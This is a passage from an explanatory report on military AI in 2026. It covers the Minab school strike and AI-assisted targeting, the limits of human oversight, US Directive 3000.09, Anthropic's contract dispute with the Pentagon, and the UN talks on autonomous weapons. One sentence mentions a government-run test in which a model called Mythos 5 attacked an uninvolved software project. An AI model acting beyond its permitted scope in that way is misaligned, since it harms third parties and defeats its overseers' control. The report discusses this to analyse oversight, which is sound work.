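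Review time became a pressing issue when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in total within a month. A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that checking each target, since many worked at once and planners could have prepared targets beforehand. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

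On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings. The investigation was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

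Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a longer Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody entered this in the main targeting database.

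Other reports suggest why the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026), which relays a *Los Angeles Times* story, attributes the failure mainly to a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not communicate with each other. Three sources told CNN that officials, for reasons of "expediency", had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. These warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

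How much the AI contributed is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, and its sources said that the inquiry had criticised old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These two accounts may differ partly because they use the word "target" differently.

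A planner without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database, much as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Minab is therefore weak evidence that Maven misread its sensor data, but better evidence that human approval adds little protection when the approver relies on the same record as the machine. If CNN's sources are right, even an on-screen warning does not help much in an organisation determined to keep up its pace.

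### The person left to take the blame

The retired US general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believes a human made the final decision at Minab. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and may have involved several layers of missteps. Even if Petraeus is right, whoever gave final approval may have seen only a record describing a military base.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot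 disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and much of the public discussion then focused on pilot error. Elish's point was that a system can take away people's practice and information while leaving them formally in charge, even if they also make mistakes.

A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in much the same position, but not everyone in a chain of approval is. An officer who had time to check a warning and dismissed it would deserve blame, and so would a superior who set a pace that made checking impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported findings on Minab show a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake". The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

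Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of dealing with the faults. A government could similarly defend a target-recommendation system that is wrong two times in three by saying that a person approves every strike.

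Green can accept that poor oversight is still better than none. In the vehicle example, even the 20-second reviewers save 594 civilian vehicles. He objects to using a human check to justify a system that the government would otherwise have to reject. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review. Secrecy makes public review harder for weapons, but an army could still test whether its oversight works.

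### Evidence for remedies

The West Point results give some support for *training*, but the nine-country experiment suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire, since people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most. Soldiers probably need practice with the particular system's failures. The Patriot crew, for example, needed to know what a false missile track looks like.

*Interface design* can make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced participants to think for themselves reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. People in the aircraft experiments also gave their own answer first, so those experiments may understate automation bias on a screen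 that shows the recommendation immediately.

Explanations of AI output have had mixed results. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved human performance more when it explained its output, though they caution that this is only an association. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust.

*Independent second checks* need different information as well as different people. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared each database entry with new satellite images might have detected the playground, whereas a faster search of the old database would have confirmed the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and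 AI handled different parts of a task, which is consistent with having software find vehicles while people investigate who is in them.

An army could test whether its checks work by secretly mixing known false targets into the queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. The measured catch rate would replace the invented 30 percent. The army would have to repeat the test in bad conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, when reviewers may also see poorly.

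*Lower tempo* reduces workload and time pressure, although the aircraft experiments did not test its effect separately, because their harder rounds also hid more information. Delay also has a military drawback, since a lawful target may move away. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", which suggests that some of the speed in Iran brought little military benefit. The risk of waiting also depends on the target. An air-defence crew may have a minute before a missile arrives, but the school in Minab was a fixed building, and its playground had been visible from space for years.

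## National weapons rules and the limits set by AI companies

Governments can demand better checks on their own weapons without waiting for a treaty. The United States has had written rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and few if any other governments have published rules as detailed. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted stricter limits on the use of its models than the Pentagon sets for itself.

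### What the US directive requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive never defines "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. It also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the period and area the commander intended, or else break off or request instructions from an operator. But it sets no maximum for either, so a commander could have a loitering munition search a hundred square kilometres for two hours.

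Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out years earlier, that phrase never appears in the policy. Nor does it appear in the 2023 text. The Pentagon may field a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch, as long as senior officials approve it at two points:

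1. *Before formal development*, they check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of the risk to people and objects other than the target. They also need a plan for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review.
2. *Before fielding*, they check the test results, the operators' training and a completed legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

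The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The head of research must also approve it before development, and the head of acquisition must do so before fielding.

Four kinds of weapon do not need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
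- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by firing at objects in a sudden or massed attack
- supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

A ship's Phalanx gun would normally qualify for an exemption, but the loitering munition would not. The unit gives the munition a class of target, "military vehicles", which does not count under the directive as a specific group that an operator has selected.

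The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need new approval before using such a weapon autonomously. But because the software is already installed, a drone unit that has lost its radio links to jamming will be tempted to use it.

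The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need", but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic considers the waiver a significant loophole and complains that the process has little transparency.

It is hard to tell whether senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had needed the review, or officials had waived it. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

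### What Congress and the president have changed

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements from the annual defence acts for 2024 to 2026, none of which lets Congress veto a particular weapon. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver.

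On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

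A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

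The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something like this in June, in its draft of the 2027 defence act. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would turn the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. Such records would provide traceability similar to what states dropped from the UN text. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed a final act by the start of December.

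### How a legal review works

Lawyers and technical staff inside a defence ministry usually carry out the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. They first ask whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright, as with lasers designed to blind people. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can approve it with conditions, such as a ban on launching it over a town.

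The reviewers can rely on a soldier to distinguish military targets from civilian ones when the weapon is a rifle, but no soldier will look at the loitering munition's target before it strikes. They therefore need to know how often the software mistakes a bus for an army truck, at what times of day and in what kinds of place. That information comes from the engineers' tests, so the legal opinion can only be as reliable as those tests.

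Researchers usually put the number of states known to conduct these reviews at about twenty or fewer, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. Other states may conduct reviews in secret. States that buy weapons abroad have the same duty to review them, but may have to rely on whatever test results the seller gives them.

### Software that changes after its review

An army that wants to be 95 percent confident that its munition wrongly matches fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. A munition with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would get through that many trials without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000 takes about 60,000 trials without a mistake. If engineers then retrain the classifier, the earlier trials tested a different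 program, and the new version may fail on a kind of van that the old one handled well, even if it is better on average.

The calculation also assumes that the test vehicles are representative of those the munition will encounter. Shaya's radar software did far worse in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones, and a reviewer who saw only the results from familiar places would have thought it excellent.

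Directive 3000.09 addresses both problems. It requires further testing when a fielded weapon is changed, and new senior approvals if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". However, many small updates might each fall short of that threshold and together produce a very different weapon. Liang reports that the 2026 budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Pentagon's independent testing office, which is supposed to check that weapons work in realistic conditions.

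If every update needed a full review, the software would always be out of date against an enemy that changed its camouflage every few weeks. A workable compromise is to review the range of permitted changes in advance. Engineers could then retrain the classifier on new images of tanks if it still passed a fixed set of tests that they had never used for training, but adding a new type of target or moving to a different region would require another review.

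### Other governments' policies

Britain also publishes its policy, but its documents differ in their wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication, and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" from the wider policy. An official could reasonably read the first phrase as requiring less than the second.

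| State or alliance | Main published policy | Whom the policy binds | Treaty duty to review new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Defence Department staff and forces | No, but its own rules require review |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936 and the wider AI policy | Ministry of Defence staff and forces | Yes |
| NATO | Principles on responsible use of AI, revised in 2024 | Nobody in law; allies made a political commitment | Depends on the member |
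| China | Position papers addressed to other governments | Nobody | Yes |
| Israel | No comparable public directive | – | No |
| Ukraine | No comparable public directive | – | Yes |

A ministry can discipline an officer who ignores its policy, but it can also rewrite the policy, and a foreign victim cannot enforce it. Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. China's papers call for weapons to remain under human control but do not specify which Chinese official must ensure this. The firmest obligations in the table are in its last column, together with the IHL rules that bind every state regardless of what it has published.

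### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the contract terms from the later court opinion.

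In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued publicly that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon answered that the law and its own policies already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

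On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", although the government could have just ended the contract and bought from another company. Three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work either. Meanwhile, the armed forces had been using the model in the Iran strikes, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline.

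Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

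On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The court considered the risk of depending on this supplier and did not decide whether Claude could safely select targets.

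Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review. The September ruling appears to be the latest in the case as of early December 2026. It allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and excluding it from contractors' defence work, even though Anthropic won in California.

Trump's June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see this as a response to Anthropic. The worry about sudden changes is reasonable, since soldiers need to know that a tool will keep working as it does now.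 But training a model to refuse certain requests also prevents its use in a sense, and the memorandum does not specify whether a refusal the company disclosed before the sale would count as preventing use.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Hegseth's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, with a clause against using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not mean manual control of the weapon, so the clause prohibits nothing unless another rule requires human control.

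OpenAI's technical limits may matter more. It said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could install them inside a weapon, and would keep running its own safety software. Cloud-only supply would keep the models out of munitions that have to work without a radio link. It would not stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to a swarm of connected drones, so the contract and the safety software would have to prevent that.

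In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles, along with a pledge about surveillance. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but leave it free to decide whether to work on a particular weapon. Google explained the change partly by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

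### Who should decide

The best argument for Anthropic's clause is that the company knows its model better than a general does. Its engineers see how the model fails in testing, including failures that a short demonstration would not reveal. This advantage is not permanent, because a government with good testers can find out for itself what a model can do. A British government institute, for example, ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved software project. The case for a supplier's veto becomes stronger if the government cuts the office that would do the testing.

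Amodei also objected on grounds of reliability, which can change. The directive already requires weapons to be reliable, so on paper the two sides wanted much the same thing and disagreed over who should decide when a model was reliable enough. An agreed test, run by people independent of both the company and the unit that wanted the weapon, would have met the reliability objection better than either a fixed ban or permission for "any lawful use". It would not satisfy people who object to killing without moral regard.

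One argument for the government's position is that a company able to withdraw its product during a war can influence how the war goes, yet voters can't remove its chief executive as they can a president. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet around Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Someone who approves of Anthropic's limits might not want Musk to make that decision. But Anthropic stated its limits in the contract before anyone relied on the model, and the Pentagon accepted them in 2025, so Anthropic was declining to sell a particular service rather than cutting it off in the middle of an operation.

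A requirement to act lawfully is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the Pentagon interprets the law of war for its own forces, reviews its own weapons in private and can rewrite the directive. Voters and legislators can hold an elected government accountable for these decisions only if they can find out about them.

A company's refusal does little to stop a weapon when another supplier is willing to help, as OpenAI's agreement showed. It also has no effect on the many weapons that use small, specialised classifiers instead of a commercial language model. But replacing Claude took the Pentagon time and effort, and the dispute brought to Congress a question that officials had until then handled mostly among themselves. Liang attributes the flurry of Senate bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. If the government can also shut a company out of its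 contractors' work for refusing a contract term, the next company will have a strong reason to accept the term quietly.

The public can read Directive 3000.09 but not the reviews carried out under it. Congress gets reports and notices of waivers but need not publish them, and the June memorandum has a classified annex. In Britain, a House of Lords committee took public evidence on autonomous weapons in 2023, but outsiders still do not normally see the legal reviews. AI companies publish their general terms and can change them at any time, while their contracts with armed forces are usually confidential. A company may not know how a customer uses its model on a classified network. Much of what the public can check about Anthropic's contract is in a court opinion, which the court wrote only because the company sued.

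## The negotiations on an international instrument

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to change than a national policy, and would entitle other states to complain about a breach. States have been discussing one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

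### From expert meetings to an agreed report

Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2026) recounts that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014, and that they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and governments should avoid describing the machines as if they were human. Delegations still disagreed about what should follow, and Digital Watch lists proposals ranging from a treaty to no further legal measures.

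In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These elements could later become part of a treaty, a set of guidelines or a declaration. The Chair introduced a draft in 2024, and the group debated it in formal meetings. Those meetings and the session before the draft was introduced took 30 days in total. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view.

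Agreement was still in doubt on the last day, 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that three diplomats thought American and Russian opposition might block the text. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called delegates back for 7.30 that evening. They then adopted the report.

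### Two tiers, and what falls into the first

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. A week after the adoption, France told a preparatory meeting that the report confirms this structure. The difficulty is deciding which weapons to prohibit.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS prohibited three kinds of use:

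- using a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or is otherwise incapable of lawful use
- using a weapon whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with an autonomous weapon.

IHL already forbids the first and third with any weapon. Neither prohibition would have stopped the two-hour search that ended at the bus, because the unit was not aiming at civilians and the munition could have been used lawfully over an empty desert. The rule on effects might have stopped it, because an officer who launches a munition over a hundred square kilometres of roads with civilian traffic will struggle to show that she could anticipate what it would hit.

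That rule appears to have been the one governments could not agree on. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises a working paper in which the ICRC complained that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of IHL. The ICRC added that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The rest of the first tier therefore mostly restates existing law. Having 128 states confirm that the law covers these weapons may still be useful, but it does not require an army that was already obeying the law to give up any weapons.

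### The late deletions

Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep only the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy those afterwards. The Chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September. The remaining prohibitions concern use, so a company could build an unlawful weapon and sell it abroad without breaching anything in the report, though arms trade treaties might prevent this.

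The next day, American and Russian diplomats had the group remove more of the text, including its wording on predictability, reliability and ethics, according to a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. 谭 (2026) summarized the investigation for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), another summary of the investigation, lists human review of targets selected by AI among the deletions.

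Xinhua adds in its summary that several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The US government may see no contradiction, because it can revise the directive on its own, whereas other governments could quote an agreed UN text against the United States for decades.

According to the UN transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Switzerland regretted losing elements it considered central, and Panama regretted losing the guidance on applying human judgement in practice and the reference to ethics. France said experts still had to settle several issues, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States also wanted more work on modified weapons,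 but attributed the gap to a lack of time. Nobody blocked the report, and Human Rights Watch still judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) records that states never agreed on an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working.

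They did endorse the GGE's elements and gave the group a new task for 2027 and 2028, which is to draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The group is to examine how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report, due at the 2028 meeting of the parties, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, with 2027 sessions from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

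Governments had arrived with very different plans.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven-country group | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

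*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises both powers, but he gives times and successive drafts. A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening other delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few delegates seemed to know what that was. It became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Its head of delegation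 was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. That is partly justified, since the GGE must now draft an instrument rather than just its elements, and has a deadline for recommending what kind of instrument it should be. But the recommendation also needs consensus, so a state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

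### What governments want, and why

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology and tactics change, and that governments can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials have long worried that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. Flexibility is a good reason to keep test methods and error rates out of a treaty, but a weaker reason to avoid a general prohibition. The CCW's parties have also amended a binding protocol before, when they tightened their rules on mines in 1996. The American timetable weakens the argument about speed, because it would have produced a first version two years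 after the seven countries wanted a finished draft.

Russia still holds that existing law is enough. It wants the subject to stay in the CCW and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. An earlier Russian paper, which Jurist cites, asked the GGE to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. However, lawyers and governments read existing law in opposite ways, for example on whether a machine may verify targets. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

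China has avoided committing to a particular outcome. In September it said that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2018 it had announced support for banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly. India was more explicit about its reservations, saying that it does not want rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise a technology, and that states "inhabit different security realities". It would like the GGE to become a forum where governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home, which is close to what the United States proposes. Israel has told the GGE over several years that existing IHL is an adequate framework and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

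Several European governments want negotiations but would not fix the outcome in advance. France said that the next mandate could be a negotiating one, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Switzerland wants a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments, and warned that simply renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency. Britain spoke of preserving the consensus and did not ask for a treaty. These governments calculate that an agreement including the major military powers is worth some delay. The November result suggests that this flexibility helped keep the process going, but it changed the American and Russian positions very little.

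Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol on a fixed timetable. They argued that the remaining disputes should be addressed in the negotiation itself, because another round of discussion would only repeat them. Panama suggested cutting the GGE's meetings to five days a year if the group was going to have the same conversation again.

In August the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The argument for a stricter rule on people is that their legal protection can change in a moment if they surrender or are injured. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

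Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on systems that target people. It had asked for a one-year deadline and had advised states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but states did not take the advice.

### What 163 votes and 98 supporters measure

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution about the talks by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

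The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". It did not specify a binding one, so a government that wants only guidelines could vote for it. The vote was also open to the more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW. The campaign counted positions on a *binding* instrument and, according to Jurist, included states that are merely open to negotiating one. Its figure also relies on its own reading of diplomatic statements, which are often vague.

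So 163 overestimates support for a treaty, and 98 may overestimate how many states would ratify one soon. Neither number is decisive inside the CCW, because a single objection can prevent consensus. But the resolution shows how isolated the opponents are on the narrower question of whether to start negotiations.

### What anyone could verify

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) distinguishes the choice of forum from the choice between binding rules and political commitments. Whatever states choose, they will have trouble checking whether others comply.

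Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but autonomy depends largely on software. An update may allow a drone that needed human approval to attack without it, with no visible change to the drone. Reading the code would show an inspector only what was installed that day, and few governments would allow it. Just before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

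Some evidence is harder to hide. If investigators recover a drone with a camera, a processor and no radio, they know it was not waiting for anyone's approval. A target library that includes human figures would be hard to justify under a ban on targeting people. Limits on area and duration are harder to verify, because wreckage does not show what limits an officer set before launch. Checking them would require the mission logs, which a treaty could require armies to preserve and open to an agreed investigator after a strike like the one on the bus. States could also publish summaries of their legal reviews, though these would include only what each government chose to disclose.

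Opponents of a treaty conclude that it would restrain only honest states. The same reasoning applies to the duty of distinction, which no inspectorate enforces either, yet few governments want to abolish that duty. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them in war, also works without inspectors. But armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, whereas drones that can keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio link are already valuable in Ukraine. States would therefore be much more tempted to cheat on a treaty covering autonomous weapons.

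### Staying in the CCW

The best reason to keep the talks in the GGE is its membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In a 2024 submission, the United States called the GGE the best opportunity for international progress. South Korea, India and South Africa warned in September that separate processes would fragment the rules, although South Africa wants a treaty.

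A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) binds only the states that join it. As of May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would have to be adopted by consensus. It might attract a similar number of states, including the major powers, but would probably contain only duties they think they already have. States would probably verify compliance through national reports and meetings to discuss them. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

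Stop Killer Robots (2026) and Panama have both pointed to Article 8 of the convention, a little-used way around part of the problem. If one party proposes a new protocol and a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, which looks attainable. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore probably block a new protocol at the conference, even though it could not prevent the conference from being convened.

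### A treaty made elsewhere

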